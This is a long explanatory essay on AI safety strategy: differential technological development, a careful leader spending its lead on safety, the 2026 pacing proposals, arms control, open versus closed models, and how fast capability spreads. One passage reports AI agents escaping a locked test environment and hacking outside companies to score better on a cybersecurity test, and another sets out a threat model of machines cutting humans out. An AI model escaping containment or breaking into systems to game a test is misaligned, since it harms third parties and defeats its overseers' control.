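Yudkowsky took the speeds of safety work and capability work more or less as given, but other writers treat both as choices. Donors and governments decide how much safety research gets done, and companies and governments could slow the development of more capable systems, so whether a safety theory or a dangerous machine comes first is not settled in advance. In the earlier example, halving the speed of capability work let the safety team tie with four sharing groups. Doubling the speed of safety work would do the same, as would speeding it up by half while slowing capability work by a quarter.

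### Favouring safety research

Bostrom set out the idea of differential technological development in a 2002 paper on human extinction. He doubted that people could hold back a useful technology for ever, but thought they could influence which technologies came first. He argued that they should speed up protective technologies and slow dangerous ones, so that defences are ready in time. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the weapons, because a technology that many people share is very hard to contain.

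Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both of the Singularity Institute, applied this to AI in a 2012 chapter. They used the term "differential intellectual progress", which also covers philosophy and mathematics, and recommended that work on AI safety outpace work on AI capability. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom conjectured that if research continues at all, people will eventually develop every important capability that is technically possible. If so, people can mostly choose only the order in which those capabilities arrive. A single donor can follow part of this advice without a treaty, by funding safety work to speed it up.

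In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor John McGinnis (2010) argued that the United States should fund research on Friendly AI instead of banning or heavily regulating AI. Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, had proposed that scientists swear an oath not to work on machines that might displace humanity. McGinnis expected many scientists to refuse the oath, governments to overrule some who took it, and industry to tempt the rest. He added that even a scientist who meant to keep it could not tell in advance which discoveries would advance AI. He also argued that if the United States alone gave up AI, it would strengthen the worst governments, and that nobody could verify a global ban because AI research "can be done in a garage", whereas a nuclear bomb takes a large industrial plant.

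The leading AI projects now bear little resemblance to work done in a garage. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI. Large data centres are hard to hide. This weakens McGinnis's point about verification for the training of the most capable models, though the point still applies to people who adapt smaller ones.

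His plan for spending the money was more careful than his case against a ban. He reasoned that a government could not offer a prize for Friendly AI because it could not define the goal clearly enough. He instead proposed grants like those the US National Institutes of Health gives for medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and included safeguards. The programme would start cheaply and expand if it worked. If the resulting systems kept a head start in computing power, people could use them to find defences against less friendly ones.

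Every successful project funded by these grants would also advance capability, so the grants would not quite be differential development. A rival could copy the advance and leave out the safeguards. McGinnis was also much less worried about the technical problem than the Singularity Institute, whose work he cited. He thought indifference to people would be far easier to fix than malevolence, since programmers could make a machine weigh human values. Yudkowsky's circle agreed that indifference was the danger but thought fixing it was the hard part of the problem.

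In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 colleagues wrote in *Science* that major technology companies and public funders should devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI papers were about safety. Unlike a fixed sum, a share of the budget means that safety spending grows whenever capability spending does.

Whether a third would be enough depends on how hard the problem is. In Wei Dai's example, where Friendly AI takes twice as much work as Unfriendly AI, researchers with a third of all effort would finish only a quarter of the safety work before Unfriendly AI arrived. They would need two-thirds of all effort to finish at the same time. If the work has to be done in sequence, extra money may not buy even this much progress.

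Safety research can also make AI more capable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's comparisons of a model's answers to train it towards the kind they prefer. Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop the method to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT, which did much to intensify commercial competition.

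The policy researcher Miles Brundage thought such overlap might be good news. In comments in *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, he suggested that firms might pay for safety out of self-interest if customers rewarded it, or if AI had to work closely with people to be useful. One reader replied that cases where incentives already help should not change where people concentrate their efforts. This seems right as advice to a donor, because the safety work most worth favouring is the work nobody can sell, which is probably also the least useful to a reckless competitor.

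### Spending a lead on safety

A leading developer can both favour safety research and give it more time. Suppose a company has a one-year lead over its nearest rival. As its systems approach a dangerous level, it stops making them more capable and moves its staff and computers to safety research for up to a year. If the work succeeds, the company builds the next generation safely and perhaps uses it to protect everyone from less careful developers.

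Under this strategy, the careful leader has only as much time for safety work as its lead over other groups, and anything that spreads capability shortens that lead. If each step in the safety theory takes two years, as in the earlier example, a one-year lead is enough time for half a step.

A careful company might also change how its rivals behave. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes this as part of the reason for founding Anthropic, which he runs. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", the company adopts good safety practices, and competitors copy them because they would otherwise lose staff or customers. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He denies that the aim is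 to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He admits, however, that the method works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field.

Supporters of the careful-leader strategy hope to get more out of a short lead by having AI systems do the safety research. Faster systems would speed up serial work, though running more copies would not help much. If the systems worked through each problem ten times as fast as people, they could do ten years of successive steps in one year, which is half the length the example gives Yudkowsky's chain. The systems would need to be good at research before they became too dangerous to use, and people would need some way to check their results. The same systems would probably be good at capability research too, so the leader would have to resist using them for it.

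In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) calls the companies' plans for this "nebulous". He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, do not believe that people will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, even with such help.

Developers could instead combine their leads by collaborating. Bostrom expected collaboration to slow progress and help teams share ideas about safety. He thought they should begin early, while nobody knew who would benefit most, although the project would then seem less important. In a later revision of *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Brian Tomasik pointed out that rival teams also keep capability ideas from each other. Collaboration might therefore speed up both safety and capability work, and he could not tell which effect was larger. The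 earlier example gives some reason for worry, because the capability groups in it beat the safety team by sharing.

### Arms control for software

Slowing capability work usually requires competitors to agree. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Carl Shulman (2009), a researcher at the Singularity Institute, examined a common objection to proposals for regulation, that competition between countries would defeat any limits, as it had sometimes defeated limits on nuclear weapons. He thought software differed from nuclear weapons in important ways, and he developed the comparison with Stuart Armstrong in a later abstract.

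A small lead could matter far more with AI than it did with nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the United States did not turn its four-year lead into a lasting monopoly. Shulman and Armstrong argued that an intelligence explosion could put a country many generations of technology ahead of a rival that was only months behind. The leader might then be able to disarm even a nuclear power safely, which gives every government a strong reason to race.

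AI could also cause a catastrophe during its development. The Manhattan Project's scientists considered whether a test might set fire to the atmosphere and concluded that this was extremely unlikely. There is therefore little historical evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a serious risk to everyone. With AI, the whole world would share the risk of an accident, while the winner would take most of the gain. Shulman and Armstrong expected the powers with the most optimistic or cavalier view of the danger to be more likely to take the lead.

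Both differences give countries more reason to want a treaty than they had with nuclear weapons, but getting one would be harder. A nuclear programme needs rare materials and large specialised equipment, while AI research needs skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch both very closely. Punishing a violation afterwards might not work, because a country that secretly started an intelligence explosion could become strong enough to ignore sanctions.

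Shulman and Armstrong suggested that AI itself could offer a way out. If early systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a disaster, those powers might use the systems to enforce safety rules and "go slow" on later steps. This is the careful-leader strategy carried out by governments. Shulman and Armstrong recognised the danger that a national monopoly on such technology might lead to permanent totalitarianism. They also thought that people could very probably avoid the risk of an accident if they had plenty of time and a careful central effort.

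### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, though they did not call for an immediate one. They argued that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he wanted the labs to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

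The same month, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. Altman later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

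In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave this incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. He proposed three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that somebody can check whether the companies keep their safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
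- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei had thought a pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time could not deceive people or act on their own to any important degree. He compared studying them for alignment to studying human psychology in bacteria. The models of 2026 could do these things, so researchers could learn from them. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment.

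If he is right, safety researchers have to wait for suitable models to study as well as for earlier results. A year of delay now would then be worth more than it was in 2013, when Yudkowsky wished for twenty years. This conclusion serves the commercial interests of someone who sells the models. But Karnofsky, who had no such interest, made a similar argument in 2012, saying that theory written so far ahead of AGI would probably be irrelevant.

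In his November essay, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and government power to block dangerous training or releases. The most specific proposal would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Normally, a company can use a new model to help build the next one as soon as it is ready, so each round of Good's loop may take less time than the last.

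Researchers could keep using the older model during the wait, so they would lose only the extra speed that the new model would have given them. The wait should have the most effect when progress is fastest, because 75 days is about a fifth of a year-long round but all of a 75-day one. Lifland's group supports the idea, though it estimates the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

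OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal the same day. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with each company proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Lifland is sceptical of rules that tie permission to evidence of safety, at least for now. He expects officials to face disputed judgement calls however careful the procedure, because so little is known about assessing these risks. He sees more promise in caps on the computing power companies use for AI research. Inspectors can at least measure computing power, although a cap would slow useful research as well as dangerous research.

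Antitrust law may prevent companies from arranging a slowdown among themselves, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products can look very much like a cartel. An article in Lawfare quotes a leading developer that expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same. Such a promise would achieve little if nobody could lawfully organise the others. The article argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages cooperation on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause.

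### Rivals and the size of the lead

Some rivals may refuse to slow down. David Chalmers, quoted by Tomasik, discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that the United States would not try to prevent advanced AI, because this would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was among those who made a similar argument in September 2026. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all backed Amodei's call within hours, but nobody in China was having a comparable change of heart.

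Amodei accepts much of this objection. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those in authoritarian states, above all China, or projects there that don't slow down will overtake them. This extends the argument about a careful leader to a group of countries. It also explains why he wants to keep export controls on China while seeking an agreement with it. Controls that slow Chinese developers give American ones more time to work on safety.

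Lifland thinks this budget is far too small. His group believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the Chinese government were determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

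The dispute depends mostly on how long the safety work will take. A modest lead could provide much of that time if the work takes a year or two, but if it takes a decade, no plausible lead will be long enough, and China has to be part of the arrangement.

*America First*, a Substack essay, suggests another possible reply to the worry about rivals. Slowing the American labs would probably slow open models elsewhere too, if those models owe much of their progress to the labs. The labs might also keep their lead by slowing only the release of new capabilities while internal work continued. The essay calls all this speculation. Even if it is true, slower releases would do little about the danger that worries Amodei most, because AI systems speed up AI research inside the companies.

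### Who gains from restraint

Sacks also objects that Amodei's plan is "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Audits and risk assessments are fixed costs, which large companies can absorb, especially if they sell a single family of models. Sacks says these requirements do not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If an assessment cost $5 million, for instance, a company with billions in revenue would barely notice, but a ten-person firm might have to close.

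VandeHei and Allen point out in reply that safety advocates have long worried about small models, particularly those that people can download and strip of most safeguards. This is a reason to have some rules for small models, but it does not make the rules cheaper. A better answer is to limit the expensive duties to frontier developers, the companies that Amodei's proposals are about. Sacks's objection would then depend on how lawmakers defined a frontier developer and whether they later changed the definition.

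His two objections are also hard to reconcile. Slowing the leading companies should help followers catch up, which is what he fears in the case of China, but that makes it a poor way to protect those companies. Both objections can be true only if the rules burden American start-ups but not foreign competitors. A badly written national law could do that, but this is more an argument for simpler rules and an international agreement than for having neither.

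People who want regulation share some of his suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks President Trump is foolish to say no regulation is needed, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He also notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market.

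Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and keep their advantage. Its leaders therefore have a commercial and a political reason to keep building while they ask everyone to build more slowly. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this draws other companies into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices. He considers this a bad trade because he believes that even the best practices are inadequate, and that a company could encourage good practices from second place. Amodei concedes that second place would work to some extent, but says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that it does not always do so.

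In September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic has since taken some voluntary steps, including briefly delaying training of its next model, but a company that goes much further alone loses its lead to competitors that have made no commitments. Amodei now says that only a law can make every company comply, but Congress had not passed one eleven weeks after his first essay.

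## The case that wide spread makes AI safer

Yudkowsky and Amodei both think that every new group able to build advanced AI leaves less time. Others think the new groups make everyone safer. They argue that no project will get far ahead if knowledge moves freely, that evenly matched systems can hold each other in check, that outsiders find faults a closed team misses, and that people learn to make AI safe by using it. They also fear what a company or government might do if it alone controlled the most capable machines.

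### Why one project might not leap ahead

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which improves its own tools in secret, uses the better tools to improve them again, and emerges only when it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. The team lost most of its funding a few years later and never came close to displacing anybody. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool depends on thousands of small insights, which usually come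 from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson then listed what determines how far ahead the winner of a technological contest finishes. The winner's lead grows if competitors start with unequal resources, if one win helps to secure the next, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if information leaks, or if competitors follow common standards, supply each other or own shares in each other. With more competitors, the best one beats the second best by less but the average by more.

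Hanson thought that whether one AI project could get far ahead of the others depended on how much progress came from architecture, a system's basic design, and how much from content, the many smaller pieces that make it useful. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content that developers can share, the whole industry may grow very fast while no single project gets far ahead. To leap ahead alone, a project would need a series of deep insights that nobody else had. Twenty such insights, each doubling the system's power, would multiply it by about a million, and Hanson thought even that would be far from enough.

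Yudkowsky doubted that AIs could trade content easily, because systems with different designs would in effect think in different languages. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of the debate, sides with Hanson on this point. Developers routinely reuse what one trained model has learned for many other tasks, and can sometimes merge two related image models by averaging their parameters, though a reader objected that the averaging seemed specific to that kind of model. Hanson did worse on another prediction. He called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence, but large language models came from something close to that combination. In his defence, their raw data is mostly human writing, and he had said that any AI would need to inherit much of what people already know.

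Even if AIs develop at similar rates, as a group they might leave people behind. Yudkowsky called this the weak point in Hanson's case, because machines with no built-in concern for people would find it easy and very profitable to act together to cut slow, defenceless humans out of the system. Hanson replied that the machines would rely on property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to endanger those institutions by exterminating people. He also wanted developers to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for plausible harm, as he thought the owner of a pit bull should. The prospect of paying would make them test their systems and slow down where necessary. His answer becomes less convincing as machines come to depend less on human customers, owners and courts.

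### Open code and a society of machines

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, doubted that anyone could guarantee the behaviour of a machine far more intelligent than its makers, and hoped only to improve the odds. Both worked on Goertzel's open-source project, OpenCog. They believed open development was probably safer, though they admitted this was an intuition. They distrusted elite groups that claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". Citing the open-source programmers' maxim "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", they argued that closed teams rarely get criticism as thorough as public projects do. Secrecy also might not keep dangerous people out, because somebody could seize the project by force, subvert its leaders or persuade a member to defect.

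The Singularity Institute helped to found OpenCog but later came to prefer closed development. Goertzel and Pitt themselves stated its worry about open code, which is that terrorists could copy the code and build something terrible. They took some comfort from the fact that much dangerous knowledge is already public and terrorist groups make little use of it, apparently because few of their members can turn published science into working technology. This was a fair observation in 2012, but a capable AI might supply the skill these groups lack along with the knowledge.

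Goertzel and Pitt also proposed a society of AGIs, following the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. If its members are about equally powerful and have roughly similar ethics, the others can correct one that goes astray, especially if they can inspect each other's minds. Goertzel and Pitt conceded that this would not protect against a member that suddenly became far more intelligent while its ethics changed. The proposal therefore works only if Hanson is right that sudden leaps in intelligence are unlikely.

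Goertzel and Pitt drew the unusual conclusion that people should build AGI sooner. They argued that the same ideas would produce slower progress on the computers of 2012 than on those of 2022, so an early start would let theories of machine ethics develop alongside real systems. Waiting would give the advantage to people who cared little about ethics and had enormous computing power. Yudkowsky also feared powerful hardware, but he wanted it to improve more slowly and theory to have more time. The years of slower computers that Goertzel and Pitt hoped to use are now over. Their argument that researchers learn about safety from working systems, which Amodei also makes, has lasted better. That learning requires somebody to build and study such a system, but it doesn't follow that everybody should have a copy.

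### Power in few hands

When OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company, it promised to encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. Its founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced this wording the same day, and it also appears in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), but OpenAI's own page now has "as possible", without "safely". Elon Musk, one of the founders, told an interviewer that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI" (Bostrom, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, 2017). He reasoned that if everybody had AI's powers, no small group could have a superpower.

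In July 2026, after reports that American officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 29 other companies and industry groups signed a letter supporting open-weight models. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they argued that more teams can find and fix a model's faults when its weights are public, and that defenders against AI-assisted cyberattacks need models about as capable as the attackers'. They also warned that a few closed models could become single points of failure and leave critical technology to a handful of providers. The signatories accepted that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Microsoft said that more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition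 Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

Many signatories have something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and a company that builds on free models would rather not pay for a closed one. Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign. In *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence drew attention, and accuses Anthropic of opposing whatever makes open models good. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) denies ever wanting a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for permanent military superiority or repression, whether or not it publishes the weights. Musk also feared concentrated power, but he wanted to give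 AI to everyone, while Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, because most of the capable ones are already Chinese, they are only months behind the best closed models in some areas, and users can often remove their safeguards easily. The recommendation is good if spread is unavoidable, but it leaves open whether spread itself makes people safer.

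### What openness does, now and later

Bostrom examined that question at length. He found that the answer depends on how far ahead one looks and on what a developer shares.

In the short run, openness lets more people use existing techniques at almost no extra cost. Over a longer period, it also affects the incentive to invent new ones. A rule that made every developer share everything could reduce investment, because companies could no longer profit from keeping discoveries secret. But researchers would duplicate less work, and companies would still have reasons to pay for research, since even a brief head start is valuable and talented young researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom could not say which effect would be larger. He thought one developer's voluntary decision to share would probably speed up AI, and that faster progress would probably be good over this longer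 period.

For the long run, Bostrom considered whether people could control very advanced AI and whether those who controlled it would serve the common good. Faster progress from openness would leave less time to prepare. Safety researchers already share much of their work, so a general move towards openness would help them less than everyone else. Bostrom expected the speed-up to be modest, and noted that it might look like a benefit to someone who cares mainly about people alive today, because almost 1% of them die each year and superintelligent AI might save many.

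He worried more about the race. If every group has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more groups will be near the front and the leader's margin will shrink. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is ready. A developer with a one-year lead can do this work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind. If enough groups are competing, one of them would be willing to go ahead without the mechanism. A smaller lead also makes it harder for the leader to accept a safe system that performs worse, such as one that runs a hundred times slower. These are strong reasons to expect less caution, although in a later model by Gan, ideal open sharing slows a race.

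Openness also lets outsiders work on safety, which Bostrom counted as an important benefit. People can fool themselves about the safety of their own AI more easily than about its abilities, because they get less objective feedback on safety. Outsiders may correct this bias, and they have less to gain from making the system more powerful.

He was less impressed by the idea that many AIs would check each other. If developers all start from the same code, their systems may share the same flaw. Different systems can also interact in unexpected ways, as simple trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. And a balance of power among AIs need not protect anyone else, just as competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once existed.

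Openness also does not always prevent power from becoming concentrated. Bostrom gives a simple model in which an AI needs *k* missing ideas and each researcher finds a given idea at a rate *r* per year. In *y* years, a person working alone finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e⁻ʳʸ, and a team of *n* people finds it with probability *q* = 1 − e⁻ʳⁿʸ. The team is (*q*/*p*)ᵏ times as likely as the individual to find all the ideas. At a rate of 0.05 over ten years, a team of ten has about 100 times the individual's chance if five ideas are missing, but only 2.5 times if one is missing. Publishing reduces the number of ideas each group must find for itself, so it helps small groups most. If hardware is already plentiful, a small group could add the last idea and take control. If hardware is scarce, openness instead favours the governments and companies that can afford the hardware.

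Bostrom therefore judged different kinds of openness separately.

| What a developer shares | What it helps | What it risks | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Wider use, and safety work by outsiders | A closer race with less room to pause | Good in the near term, worrying near the final stage |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Safety at every group that adopts them | Leaks of other technical details | Clearly good if the leaks are small |
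| Capabilities and forecasts | Planning by governments and the public | More pressure to race | Mixed |
| Goals and governance | Trust, and support for projects with widely shared aims | Little | Generally good |

Sharing scientific knowledge early may do little harm if it would have spread anyway before AI became dangerous. A developer could then share at first and stop later. But Bostrom pointed out that a policy of openness that the developer can reverse is not a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. OpenAI, for example, began with promises of openness and now keeps the weights of its leading models private.

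The table also weakens the argument that scrutiny by many people requires wide spread. A company can let outside experts look for faults, as Amodei proposes for evaluators, without giving the model to every other group. But the company then chooses, or at least influences, who gets access. Public weights allow research by people the company would never have invited.

### A fault that one user can trigger

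Shared scrutiny works best when people can repair the fault before it does much damage. Bostrom describes a case where they cannot, in which biotechnology makes it cheap to engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, while protection against it remains too expensive. Suppose an open-weight model can guide its users through the work, and each person able to finish it has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of releasing the organism, on purpose or by accident. The yearly chance of a release is about 1% with ten such people and about 63% with a thousand.

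A million careful users would not lower these figures much. They might find the model's dangerous ability within hours and persuade its developer to release a safer version, but an attacker could keep the old one. Giving defenders equally capable AI helps only if defence is affordable. It often is in computer security, where whoever finds a flaw first can repair it, and the companies' July statement is most persuasive there. Hanson's insurance scheme also fails, because no developer could pay for a ruined biosphere. He allowed for this in 2008, when he wrote that the makers of extremely destructive creations might bear less of the losses than they gained from success, which could justify wider regulation.

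Supporters of spread can reasonably reply that thieves and insiders can take closed models too, and that a permanent dictatorship would also be a harm that careful people could not undo. Restricting AI to three companies leaves fewer people able to release an organism, but it gives the leaders of those companies far more power. The case therefore supports withholding particular dangerous abilities more than keeping all capable models closed. Developers would have to find those abilities before release and remove them so thoroughly that users couldn't restore them. If users can easily strip out safeguards, as Hedlin warns, refusing to release the most dangerous models may be the only safe choice.

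### Whether the race has a finish line

If nobody can win an AI race, there is less reason to hurry or to fear that others will catch up. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that competition in AI has no clear end, unlike the space race, which ended when one side reached the Moon. A country can gain a temporary lead, but others then copy its work, so racing ahead can speed up its rivals. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to spend extra computing time reasoning before it answers. OpenAI revealed little about the method, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

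Arbel and Tokson recognise one possible exception, AI that improves itself. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit it, and they think competitors would catch up soon after their own systems began improving themselves. But the value of a lead depends on the speed of progress as well as on its length in months. A developer six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if ability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. A leader might use such an advantage to prevent the rival from ever catching up. Shulman and Armstrong had this danger in mind when they compared AI with nuclear weapons.

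A disaster would also end the contest, whoever was ahead. Arbel and Tokson agree, and compare the rush to superintelligence without reliable alignment to "a race toward a brick wall". They want safety standards, international agreements and a measured pace for frontier development, so their argument weakens the case for racing but does not show that wide spread is safe. If knowledge leaks as easily as they believe, it also reaches the least careful group sooner.

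Five questions of fact separate Yudkowsky's pessimism, the hope that favouring safety or slowing capability will be enough, and the belief that spread protects people. How quickly do capabilities spread from the leading developers to everyone else, and does any developer keep a lead long enough to use it for safety? Does safety research grow fast enough, and produce enough results that work, to keep up with capability? How much does an extra year reduce the danger if some safety work must be done in sequence and some must wait for better models? Does competition make developers cut corners, or watch each other and copy good practices? Once a safety method exists, does it reach every group that can build a dangerous system, including those that would rather not use it?

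## How fast AI capability spreads from the leaders

In 2026, anyone could download AI models about as good as the best commercial models from two to ten months earlier. Estimates of this lag vary depending on who measured it and what they tested. The lag is the time a careful leader has before other groups have the same capability. Most measurements use open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can copy, run and alter, because outsiders can test these models and know when they were released.

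### How capability gets out

When a leader publishes a method, rivals no longer have to search for it. Even if the method is unpublished, rivals learn from the leader's success that the search is worth making. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite having little public information to work from.

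When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone who downloads them gets the finished model without paying to train it. A follower can also send a leader's model a great many questions and train its own model to produce similar answers. People loosely call this distillation, and it requires only a customer's access. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens, or word fragments, are enough to distil the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. MiniMax, one of three Chinese developers that Anthropic has accused of this practice, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. The copies are imperfect, especially the small ones. DeepSeek-R1 correctly answers 71.5% of a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 62.1% for a distilled model with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% for one with 1.5 billion.

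Staff who change employers take their knowledge with them, though some move to the leaders rather than away from them. Suppliers also spread capability. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, describes a market in training environments, which are practice tasks that a model learns from by trial and error. The few leading American companies pay very high prices for new environments, and the companies close behind, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount.

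Cheaper computing and more efficient methods help followers even if nothing leaks. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model with 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about eleven times as large. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150 on Epoch AI's capability index.

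A leader acting alone can close some of these channels by ending publication and keeping its weights private. It can also cut off customers who seem to be harvesting its model's answers, or limit its best model to a few customers, though that costs revenue. High pay helps it keep some staff. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

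But a leader cannot stop other developers from releasing weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, but only for two weeks. No one can stop rivals from thinking of better methods, and only a government can restrict the supply of chips. Even then, followers can smuggle chips or rent computing power through the cloud.

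### How researchers measure the lag

Models have often been given different tests, so researchers use a technique from exam marking to put them on one scale. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a simple version. Each model has a capability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*)). A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI finds the values of *θ* and *δ* that best fit all the results. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar method but adds a number for how sharply each benchmark, or standard test, separates strong models from weak ones.

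For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months. This method favours open models, because it counts an open model as level with a closed one if it wins in just 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. If the open model must have the higher score, the average lag is six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, and Epoch AI has found that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, so the gap equals about seven months of progress. All three estimates cover the same few months of releases.

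An earlier Epoch AI estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was about three months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The later estimate of four months falls within that interval, so the increase may not reflect a real change.

Other groups have used different tests and different rules:

- CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on nine benchmarks, two of which the public cannot see.
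- UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking. The institute set models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated computer networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index.
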